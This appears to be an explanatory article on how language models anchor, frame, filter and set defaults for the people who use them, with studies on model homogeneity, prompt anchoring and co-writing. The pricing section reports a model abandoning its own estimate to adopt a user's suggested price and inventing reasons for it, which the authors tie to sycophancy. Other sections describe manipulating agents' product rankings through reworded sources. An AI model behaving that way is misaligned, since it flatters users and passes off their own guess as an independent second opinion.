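# Anchoring, framing and filtering when a language model sits between people and their work or messages

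## Anchors, frames, filters and defaults: the basic ideas

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text in reply to a request. People now use such models for much of their everyday reading and writing. The model finishes a sentence, drafts a letter, summarizes a report or recommends an answer, and a person then accepts, changes or rejects the result. The person still decides, but seeing the model's text first, or instead of the original, can affect the decision.

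Suppose a client emails a project manager to ask when the report will be ready, who will present it, and what happened about the mistake on last month's invoice. A language model in the manager's email program drafts a reply. The draft thanks the client for their patience, promises the report for Friday, names a presenter and ends by offering a phone call. The manager changes Friday to the following Monday and sends it.

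Left alone, the manager might have looked at the calendar and promised the report for the end of the following week. Because the starting point was Friday, Monday felt like a cautious correction. This is anchoring, in which a judgement ends up closer to a value or answer the person saw beforehand than it otherwise would have. The manager might also have apologised for the delay instead of thanking the client for their patience. That is a difference in framing, the choice of wording, emphasis or tone used to present the same facts. The reply doesn't mention the invoice, and the manager forgot the client's question about it because they were by then reading the reply and not the client's email. This is filtering, the selection of what a person does and doesn't see. The client receives the offer of a phone call only because nobody deleted it. The offer was a default, an option that takes effect,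 or text that stays, unless the person changes it.

These influences can occur together in one short message, but editing affects them differently. The manager can remove a default by deleting it. An anchor can survive editing, since "Monday" is the manager's own word, and an omission leaves no text on the screen for the manager to correct.

### Anchoring

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). The two psychologists spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of their participants. The wheel looked random, but they had rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65 (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*). Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median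 estimate was 25 among people who saw 10, and 45 among people who saw 65.

Anchors also affect experts. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment with trial judges who had more than 15 years of experience on average. Each judge considered a sentencing demand from a computer science student in the role of prosecutor. For the same crime, judges who considered a demand for 34 months in prison gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months.

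*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many earlier ones), covers 2,601 measured effects and puts the average at 0.825 standard deviations. That is large, and it stayed large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish successes. The effect was weaker or absent when the number was random or when people had merely come across it in an unrelated task. It was also smaller in studies that used incentives or tried to debias people. These findings revise the earlier view of Mussweiler and colleagues that anchoring is about as strong when the anchor is random, accuracy is rewarded or people are explicitly warned. The famous wheel is therefore not a typical anchor. Anchors seem to have more influence when they appear relevant to the question, as a model's draft normally does.

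Researchers agree less on why anchors affect estimates. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people adjust from the anchor and stop too early. On this account, a person who finds the anchor implausible moves away from it in steps and stops at the first value that seems plausible. Plausible values form a range around the truth, so the person stops at the edge nearest the anchor. For example, someone who estimates vodka's freezing point by starting from water's, 0°C, will lower the estimate only until it no longer seems wrong.

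This explanation doesn't easily account for anchors that look plausible from the start, because people then have no reason to adjust away from them. Yet such anchors also affect people's estimates. Mussweiler and colleagues cite an experiment in which estate agents read a ten-page booklet about a house. The experimenters had set the listing price in the booklet above or below the appraised value (at $83,900 or $65,900, for example), and the agents' valuations followed the listing price.

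The adjustment account also implies that people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor, since they have less time to move away from it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time pressure in any of them. In the largest, 368 people estimated quantities such as the height of the tallest redwood. Those under pressure took about 4 seconds per answer and the others about 10, and the anchors shifted both groups' estimates by about the same amount. Two of the studies are weaker evidence, because the anchoring effect itself largely disappeared with their unusual answer formats, which left little for time pressure to strengthen.

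Another explanation is selective recall, which Strack and Mussweiler call selective accessibility in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*. To decide whether the African share is above or below 65 percent, a person considers the possibility that it is 65 percent and recalls facts that fit, such as that Africa is a huge continent with more countries than one can list. Those facts then come to mind when the person gives an estimate. In their first experiment, 32 students compared one dimension of a landmark with a high or a low number (was the Brandenburg Gate taller or shorter than 150 metres, or than 25 metres?) and then estimated either the same dimension or a different one, such as its width. The high and low groups' estimates differed by 1.75 standard deviations on the same dimension and by only 0.24 on a different one. If the number alone caused the effect, switching from height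 to width should not have mattered.

Later tests have gone badly for this theory. In one experiment that supported it, people recognised words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW" faster after comparing the average price of a German car with 40,000 marks than after comparing it with 20,000. The replication record for *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, which reported that experiment, lists one attempt, by Harris and colleagues in 2019, and it failed. Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as refuted. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, argue for keeping both this theory and the adjustment account. They tracked the eyes of 97 students and found that the students searched faster and more widely when they had an anchor, which they take as a sign of selective recall.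 Signs of extra effort, which would fit adjustment, appeared only when the students estimated prices. In a second experiment, with 31 participants, people adjusted more and took longer the further the anchor was from the truth. These results are suggestive, but eye movements are indirect evidence, since a person who already has a number might search faster for other reasons.

The remaining explanation is that people in conversation usually mention a number for a reason, so a listener may infer that the right answer is near it. Mussweiler and colleagues accept that this can explain anchors of obvious relevance, such as a listing price, but point out that it cannot explain the wheel. With language models, it may well be the most important of the three explanations, because a model's answer is normally an attempt at the right answer and people may treat it much as they would a colleague's opinion.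 This is why Collins objects to calling the use of AI advice a bias.

### Framing and filtering

In the standard example of framing, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), students chose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. A separate group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme.

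Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with their prospect theory. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Describing the outcomes as lives saved sets the reference point at 600 deaths, while describing them as deaths sets it at zero. Saving 200 people is therefore worth more than a third as much as saving 600, so the certain rescue looks better than the gamble. When the outcomes are described as deaths, losing 400 people feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so the gamble looks better.

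Anyone who sees the two descriptions side by side can tell that they match, but each student saw only one. A person who reads only the model's version of an email or report is in the same position, because they have no other wording to compare it with.

Part of filtering's effect comes from what *Judgment under Uncertainty* calls availability. People often judge how common or plausible something is by the instances that come to mind. Suppose a model summarises two hundred customer comments and includes four complaints about delivery but none about billing. The reader will later remember the delivery complaints and may conclude that delivery is the problem. This can happen even when every sentence in the summary is accurate. Framing and filtering also overlap. The statement "200 people will be saved" is true, but it leaves the reader to work out that 400 will die.

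### Why defaults persist

People often keep a default even when they are free to change it. *Partitioning default effects* (2011) gives three reasons. The first is effort, since changing the default takes time or thought. The second is implied endorsement, where people assume that whoever set the default was recommending it. The third is reference dependence, where people judge the alternatives against the default, so giving it up counts as a loss. Earlier experiments had demonstrated the first two, and three new ones showed that reference dependence can also play a major part.

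All three could apply to the email. Deleting the offer of a phone call takes a second, but replacing a whole paragraph takes work. Because the model included the offer, the manager may also assume that a proper business reply contains one. Cutting the friendly sentence can also seem unfriendly, even though the manager would never have missed it in a message written from scratch. Prospect theory would predict this reaction, because it holds that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Better editing tools would reduce the effort but do little about the manager's assumption or the reluctance to seem unfriendly.

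### Two measures

Researchers need a way to state how far an anchor or a piece of advice has moved people. When a person answers both before and after seeing the advice, they can use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 70 and then settles on 55 has moved 15 of a possible 30 points, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that the person adopted it. Some weights fall outside this range. After the same advice, a person who moves from 40 down to 34 has a weight of −0.2, and one who moves up to 76 has a weight of 1.2. Many researchers reset such weights to 0 or 1, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that this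 can hide part of the effect. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero.

Rosbach and colleagues also report that people move about 30 percent of the way towards advice on average, so the person in the example would usually stop near 49. Moving halfway would generally be reasonable if the advice is well meant and independent of the person's own estimate. In one study, general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with the help of AI moved about 54 percent of the way on average.

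The anchoring index does not require a first answer. It compares two groups, one with a high anchor and one with a low anchor, and divides the gap between their typical answers by the gap between the anchors. For the wheel:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. The judges' sentences give nearly the same index as the wheel, a little under 8 months divided by 22 months. Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the index in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. A separate group estimated each quantity without an anchor, and the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates became the low and high anchors. A "high" anchor for the height of a tree is then about as extreme as one for the speed of a cat, so researchers can pool the results across questions.

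Neither number measures whether the influence helped. Moving from 40 to 55 gives a weight of 0.5 whether the true answer is 60 or 20.

### The positions a model can occupy

How these influences combine depends on where the model stands in relation to the person's work. The table lists the main positions.

| What the model does | The person sees | The person no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests during typing | an inline suggestion, meaning a continuation that the model shows at the cursor | the words that would have come next without it |
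| Drafts or rewrites | a draft, meaning a complete text to edit before use | the version that the person would have written alone or, after a rewrite, the person's own phrasing |
| Summarises | a short account of a longer text | the passages that the model left out, and the wording of the original |
| Recommends before a judgement | a proposed answer, sometimes with reasons | what the person would have concluded unaided |
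| Relays messages | a message that a model has written or changed | what the other person wrote, or would have written |

One task can involve several of these positions. A model might summarise the client's email for the manager and then draft the reply, and a model at the client's end might condense that reply. If the summary leaves out the invoice, the manager is unlikely to add it back, even when editing the draft carefully.

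The position also limits what an experiment can measure. Weight of advice works for recommendations, but only if the experimenter collects the person's own answer before showing the model's. A manager who opens a complete draft has no first answer to compare with the final one. To measure the draft's effect, researchers have to compare people who received it with people who wrote without it, or give different people different drafts.

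## What the model brings: its own defaults and its sensitivity to the prompt

The model's draft reply to the client promised the report for Friday, and the manager started from that date when choosing Monday. The model may have written Friday because it usually does when nobody supplies a date, or because something in the prompt (the request plus any documents the model receives) pointed to Friday. A person who anchors on a draft is also influenced by whatever shaped it, so it helps to know how much of the draft comes from the model's defaults and how much from the prompt.

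### Why a model has a typical answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce different replies, but the likely ones come up more often. If "Friday" has a 70 percent probability, about seven in ten managers who make the same request will see "Friday".

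The probabilities come from training. The model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so it picks up how often people write one thing rather than another. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations and usually, after that, on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely.

Preference training tends to narrow the distribution of a model's answers. In a common version, an answer's new probability is in theory proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Suppose a model opens 60 percent of its replies with thanks and 40 percent with an apology before this training. If raters' preference for thanks makes its factor ten times larger than the apology's, the ratio goes from 60:40 to 600:40, and 94 percent of replies open with thanks. Few users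 will then see the apology, even though it may have been a good opening.

Researchers mostly measure such changes with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity.

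Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, followed two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through the later stages of training. The average distance between the two models' answers to the same prompt was 0.252 after fine-tuning on examples and 0.172 after preference training. A last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, lowered it only slightly, to 0.164. The two models' answers became more alike, which isn't quite the same as each model's own answers becoming less varied. Qiu and colleagues cite mixed results on whether individual models lose variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage at which variety collapses depends on the training data, and Shypula and colleagues found that a drop in overall variety need not mean less variety among the good answers.

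### Similar answers from different companies

Switching to another company's model may not give a person a very different starting point, because different models can give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 real requests that have no single right answer, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Between different models, average similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared phrases, as when DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" to describe a range of iPhone cases.

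These figures are less striking against a closer comparison. Random pairs of answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same request will share a topic, a language and roughly a format, whoever writes them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the similarity of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median for these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the method, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

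Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. That is a strong default, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit. Neither study had human answers to the same prompts, which would be needed to settle this.

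*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared volunteers' answers with those of 23 models with downloadable weights, using 390 prompts in 13 languages. About three volunteers answered each prompt. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers by two different people, 0.750 between answers by two different models, and 0.857 between repeated answers by one model. Different models were more alike than different people in every language except Basque. But the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and length may explain part of the gap between different models and different people. Cutting all answers to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model and several people, but Davey and colleagues report no such check for different models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises work by Wenger and Kenett, who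 also found models more alike than people on standard creativity tasks, even after controlling for how the answers were structured.

What the models share is mostly content. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 25 measures and put each measure on a common scale:

normalised similarity = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within one model)

A value of 1 means that switching models changes the answer no more than asking the same model again, and 0 means that answers from two models differ as much as randomly paired ones. For overall meaning, the value was (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91. It was 0.34 for shared word sequences and 0.10 for how answers end. Across releases from 2024 to 2026, models mostly became more repetitive but less like one another. Although the embedding distance between models fell by 10 percent, a finer, sentence-by-sentence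 measure of content distance rose by 9.6 percent.

A person who asks a second model for a fresh view may therefore get the same main idea in different prose and not recognise it. This is one way variety can shrink across many users. The defaults weaken somewhat when the user asks for something else. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

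### What coding models choose when the user doesn't

A request for software leaves many decisions open, so a model's defaults can shape the result. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write the initial code for five projects without naming a language. They chose projects poorly suited to Python, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly, because Python programs run more slowly than ones in languages like C++ or Rust. The models still used Python in 58 percent of cases and never used Rust.

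The pattern was similar for libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. On 525 small Python tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The prompt asked for an external library, which might have encouraged overuse, but other wordings gave similar results. For a database project, seven of the eight models chose SQLAlchemy in all 100 attempts, and the eighth chose it in 99.

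These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently, but users probably still end up with the model's choice in the same way. Someone who doesn't name a language often can't judge whether Python suits the project, and by the time it proves too slow, switching languages means rewriting the program. Two of the reasons people keep defaults apply here, since switching takes effort and the model's choice looks like a recommendation. Asking the model for advice first helps less than one might expect, because Twist and colleagues found that the languages and libraries a model recommended were a weak guide to those it then used.

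### How the prompt anchors the model

Users also influence models, because every token in the prompt, including any irrelevant number, affects the probabilities of the tokens that follow. To measure the effect of such numbers, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions, in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. Sixty follow the same two steps as the wheel-of-fortune experiment, with questions such as how many fjords Norway has. The other forty put an irrelevant statement before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about how much a pelican weighs.

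They put each question to 11 models 100 times per condition. A two-step question counted as anchored if the high and low groups differed significantly and the anchoring index exceeded 0.4. A question with an irrelevant statement counted if the answers differed significantly from those given without the statement, and by more than 20 percent on average. By these criteria, the models were anchored on 22 to 61 percent of the questions, depending on the model. The smallest model did worst. The two reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, did best, at 22 and 25 percent. On the two-step questions, the average index ranged from 0.28 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for a very small Llama model. Huang and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range for people.

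Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for anchoring inside four small models. They gave each question nine possible answers and compared a prompt containing a slot-machine number with the same prompt with a row of Xs in its place. In all four models, the number raised the score of the matching option relative to the correct one. To see which connections carried the difference, they then ran the model on the prompt with the Xs but overwrote most of its internal activity with activity from the anchored run. High and low anchors worked through nearly the same layers. After the models were trained to follow instructions, anchoring still worked through those layers, but the connections that mattered most changed. The training did not reliably reduce anchoring. In the Qwen model, the shift towards a high anchor grew from 13 to 20 percent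 of the range of options, while in the Llama model it shrank from 4 to 2 percent.

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that an anchor moved a model less when the model was more confident, meaning that its probability was more concentrated on one answer. This held whether or not the answer was correct, so a user who sees a model stick to its figure can infer that it is confident but learns little about whether the figure is accurate. The paper also reports that high anchors had more effect than low ones.

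The evidence conflicts on whether better models solve the problem. Reasoning helped in SynAnchors and in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study in which two models haggled over 161 second-hand items, with and without an instruction to the seller to open above its target price. The seller's score was 0 at the lowest acceptable price and 1 at the target. With GPT-4o on both sides, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.98 when the seller opened high, and was still 0.92 when the buyer was informed of the tactic. With Llama 3, it rose from 0.15 to 0.78, or to 0.59 with an informed buyer. Reasoning models conceded less as buyers. Some of the seller's gain may come from harder bargaining in general, since the instruction could change more than the first offer.

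Lou and Sun, by contrast, found persistent anchoring in stronger GPT models, which neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor removed. Jhang (2026) cites that result in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* and tests much newer models. He set anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5, and described them as output from an unrelated random-number generator. The anchors had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, though screening suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the answers, which may explain its result. On the small model Qwen3-8B, the average anchoring index, calculated on logarithms, was about 0.95, meaning its answers differed almost as much as the anchors did. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's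 from 0.04 to 0.20.

### When the anchor is the user's own suggestion

The numbers people mention in prompts are usually figures that they or a colleague have in mind, rather than random ones, and the questions have no single correct answer. Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, studied this case with 350,000 price recommendations for a premium T-shirt. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini received a brief with costs, target margins and competitors' prices. Without a suggestion, their average recommendations were about $64 and $57. In one version of the experiment, the prompt included a sentence such as "An intern on the team suggested $78 to be the right price." In the other, the model first gave its own price, and the user then asked whether it was sure and mentioned the suggestion.

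| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude: average shift if suggested first | Claude: adopts it after one challenge | GPT: average shift if suggested first | GPT: adopts it after one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | 0% | −$5.26 | 0% |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | 99.6% | −$4.51 | 25.9% |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | 97.5% | +$11.42 | 32.1% |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | 63.6% | +$17.76 | 0.8% |
| $160 | +$5.20 | 12.6% | +$12.74 | 0% |
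| $1,000 | +$0.48 | 0% | +$5.55 | 0% |

When the suggested price was $78 or $70, Claude moved its own price about 45 percent of the way toward it and GPT moved about 88 percent. People usually move about 30 percent. Some movement is sensible because a suggested price can contain information missing from the brief. Both models gave less weight to absurd prices, and Claude also took account of the source. A suggestion of $52 lowered Claude's price by $2.66 when it came from an intern and by $7.92 when it came from the consulting firm McKinsey.

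Claude's response to the challenge is harder to defend. The challenge contained the same suggestion as the other version, yet at moderate prices Claude adopted it almost completely instead of adjusting partway. In one exchange it first recommended $48 as a competitive price for premium basics. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended exactly $160 and explained that the cotton and the guarantee placed the shirt in the luxury tier. Cohen and Hage-Youssef relate this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. GPT showed the reverse pattern, moving further when the prompt opened with a high price than when the price came after it had answered, so neither model was the more suggestible in both cases.

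A model's written reasons can change along with its score, as a test of model reviewers shows. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had three models score 98 health research papers from 1 to 4 and write a review of each. When the prompt supplied a guide score, the model's score matched it in 31.89 percent of cases. Since the experiment tried all four guide scores, a model that ignored them would have matched 25 percent of the time. The guide score therefore had a weak effect on average, but it was useful when it was right. Supplying the human experts' score raised the largest model's exact agreement with the experts from 64 to 84 percent.

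When the guide corrected a score that had been too low, the review also became more favourable, with more sentences about strengths and fewer about weaknesses. But the reviews did not necessarily get closer to the experts' reasoning. For papers the models had initially scored too high, the reviews covered less than a quarter of the weaknesses the experts had named, even when the guide brought the score down. A reader who sees a plausible score with fitting reasons can't tell whether the score or the reasons came first.

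### How the framing of sources passes through

The prompt can also include text written by people other than the user. When somebody asks which magnesium supplement is best, an AI agent typically searches the web, reads comparison articles and ranks the products. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, by Alhamoud, introduces FramingBench, a test that rewrites such articles without changing the product specifications. It covers 19 influence techniques from communication and advertising research, 10 kinds of consumer product and 7 models. All seven models changed their rankings when the wording changed. The strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76 percent of cases.

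*Advertising to Agents* (2026) describes a similar effect when models choose between software tools based on their descriptions. Adding superlatives to a tool's description raised its share of the choices from 50 percent to about 85 percent across the models tested. The Claude model in the test was an exception and chose the tool with superlatives 48 percent of the time. The breakdown by model comes from an unplanned analysis, so the size of the gap between models is uncertain.

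Framing becomes harder to spot when a model summarises the source. A shopper who reads "the undisputed leader in purity" in an article can recognise advertising and discount it. The model's answer may drop the phrase but still rank the product first in a neutrally worded list, so the shopper sees a recommendation without the wording that influenced it. The product in sixth place may not appear at all.

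### How a guess comes back as support

A user's guess can also influence the answer the model gives them. Suppose a manager thinks the T-shirt should cost $78 and wants a second opinion. Without a suggested price, Claude Haiku 4.5 would answer about $64. If the manager writes, "I was thinking of $78. What would you charge?", and the model gives this as much weight as the suggestions in the experiment, it would answer about $70.

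The manager's guess of $78 and the model's answer of $70 now seem to be separate judgements. They are $8 apart, whereas the model's answer without seeing the guess, $64, was $14 away, so the guess looks better than it should. Averaging the guess with the model's answer gives $74 instead of the $71 it would have given with the model's original answer. The manager meant to weight the two sides equally, but the guess also influenced the model's answer, so it ended up with more than 70 percent of the weight.

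If the manager then asks, "Are you sure? I really thought $78", the model will very probably adopt $78 outright and supply new reasons for it. Those reasons may mention real features of the product, which makes them persuasive, but the model produced them to fit a price the manager supplied. Cohen and Hage-Youssef warn that managers may mistake such an answer for an independent second opinion. The same doubt about independence applies in medicine, where a clinical trial found that the AI's list overlapped with the doctor's own.

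Checking an answer with another company's model doesn't help if both prompts include the user's guess, because both answers then lean towards it. Leaving the guess out removes that influence, but the two models may still agree because they share a default. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

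## Suggestions that appear while people write

An inline suggestion appears without a request, whereas a manager has to ask the model for a price before its answer can influence the decision. Suppose the project manager writes the reply to the client without a draft this time, types "We expect to finish the report" and stops to check the calendar. Before the calendar opens, the email program adds "by the end of the week" in grey. The manager can accept the words with one key or remove them by continuing to type, but has already read them.

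Suggestions like this are short and easy to refuse, but in several experiments they changed the points people made and, at least for a while, their opinions. Most of those experiments used assistants that the researchers had built to favor one side, so it is hard to say how much an ordinary email program influences what people write or think.

### From a pause to a finished sentence

In the classic account of writing, people recall relevant experiences and facts, put some of them into words and then judge the result. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to this sequence when suggestions appear at the cursor. They asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write a short statement about social media's effect on society, using an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They had instructed the assistant to praise social media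 for some participants and criticise it for the others. Straight after each session, the researchers replayed it on screen, stopping at the suggestions to ask the participant what they had been thinking.

A suggestion appeared when a participant stopped typing for about two seconds. People often pause to work out what to say next, so suggestions tended to arrive while an idea was still forming. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The same person started typing faster to keep suggestions from appearing.

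After reading a suggestion, the writer has to decide whether to use it. Participants found it much easier to answer "Do I agree with this?" than "What do I think about this?" Many accepted a sentence as long as it didn't contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Some also took the polished prose as a sign of expertise. One participant came to trust the suggestions after reading the first few in full, then accepted new ones before finishing the sentence.

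Writers then revised and built on the text they had accepted. One participant, who had accepted "overall, social media is good for society", deleted "overall" because they were unsure that the good outweighed the bad, then described personal experiences that supported the sentence. This resembles the manager's change from Friday to Monday. The participant made a real edit, but to a claim the assistant had supplied.

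Suggestions sometimes influenced even people who rejected them. Two participants who disagreed with the assistant kept their opinion but wrote counterarguments to it, so its suggestions still determined what they wrote about.

Bhat and colleagues call this way of working reactive writing, meaning that people compose by evaluating suggestions instead of first forming their own ideas. Their participants mostly felt in full control because they could refuse or change anything. They did have that control over each suggestion they saw, but not over which ideas the assistant suggested. This is a form of filtering, because a writer who is busy judging a sentence about addiction may never think of the point about local news that another ten seconds of thought would have produced.

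Three of the 19 participants, however, experienced the assistant mainly as an intrusion. One of them, a trained writer, complained that it jumped to examples before the introduction was finished. The interviews may also exaggerate the role of suggestions, because the interviewers stopped the replay at suggestions and asked about them. Typing records from a larger group are a useful check.

### How far the suggested topics reached the text

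Those records came from an earlier experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), which used the same task and the same kind of slanted GPT-3 assistant. Bhat and colleagues removed faulty and extreme records, which left 1,291 sessions. People wrote without AI in 462 sessions, with the favourable assistant in 423 and with the critical one in 406.

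The timings fit the interviews. People with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. A suggestion was on the screen for about 110 of those seconds. Bhat and colleagues calculated that if these people had paused only as much as the group without AI, suggestions would have been on the screen for just 72 seconds. Writers presumably spent the extra 40 seconds or so reading and judging the suggestions.

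To see whether the suggestions also affected content, the researchers used a language model to sort both the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and global connections. They compared how often the assistant suggested a topic with how much people wrote about it, both in the whole text and in only the words participants typed themselves.

| Link between suggestions and text | Whole text | Words typed by the writer |
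|---|---|---|
| Rise in a topic's share of the text when its share of suggestions is 10 points higher | 6.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Variation in topic shares that the suggestions account for | 85% | 51% |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds that the topic appears at all after at least one suggestion | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the text that people wrote with it. Participants had typed about half of that text themselves. In the last row of the table, odds 3.97 times as high mean that a topic otherwise found in 20 percent of essays would appear in about 50 percent. Odds 1.65 times as high would raise the share of writers who typed something about the topic in their own words from 20 percent to about 29 percent.

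Between a third and a half of the link remains after the accepted text is removed, depending on the measure. This is consistent with participants elaborating on suggestions or arguing with them. But the numbers probably overstate the assistant's influence, because writers also influence what it suggests. A model continues whatever the writer has typed, so someone who begins a sentence about loneliness will get a suggestion about loneliness. The part they typed then counts as self-typed text on a suggested topic, even though they thought of the topic first.

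The comparison between groups doesn't have this problem, because people were assigned to assistants at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, while people with the favourable one devoted more to global connections and to friends and family. Each group with an assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than the group without one. The suggestions therefore changed what people wrote about, although the table can't show exactly how much.

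### From the tone of a review to the writer's opinion

Researchers had seen suggestions alter people's writing before large language models were common. Kenneth Arnold and colleagues reported in 2018 that predictive text with a positive slant led people to write more positive reviews, and that a negative slant had the opposite effect, as Baumler and Daumé recount in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024). In 2020 Arnold's group linked suggestions to shorter and more predictable texts. Neither result shows whether the writers' opinions changed too, since a person might accept "delicious" to save typing and still think the food was ordinary.

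Jakesch and colleagues randomly divided 1,506 American adults into three groups of about 500. Everyone saw a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society and wrote a reply of at least five sentences. One group had no assistant. For the other two, the program added to each participant's text a hidden instruction for GPT-3 to explain why social media is good, in one group, or bad, in the other. These participants saw only GPT-3's continuation of their text, which appeared letter by letter about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing.

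A separate panel of 500 people then judged what the posts argued, one sentence at a time. Without an assistant, 38 percent of sentences argued that social media is bad for society and 28 percent that it is good. Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. (These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios, not ratios of percentages.) On a scale from −1 for bad to 1 for good, each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

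Convenience explains some of this. Participants who finished in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38, while those who took four to six minutes moved by 0.20. But the slower group had ample time to write five sentences, and their posts still leaned towards the assistant's side. Most participants also did some of the writing themselves. They wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely on their own, accepted only 11.5 percent whole, and started the rest and let the model finish them.

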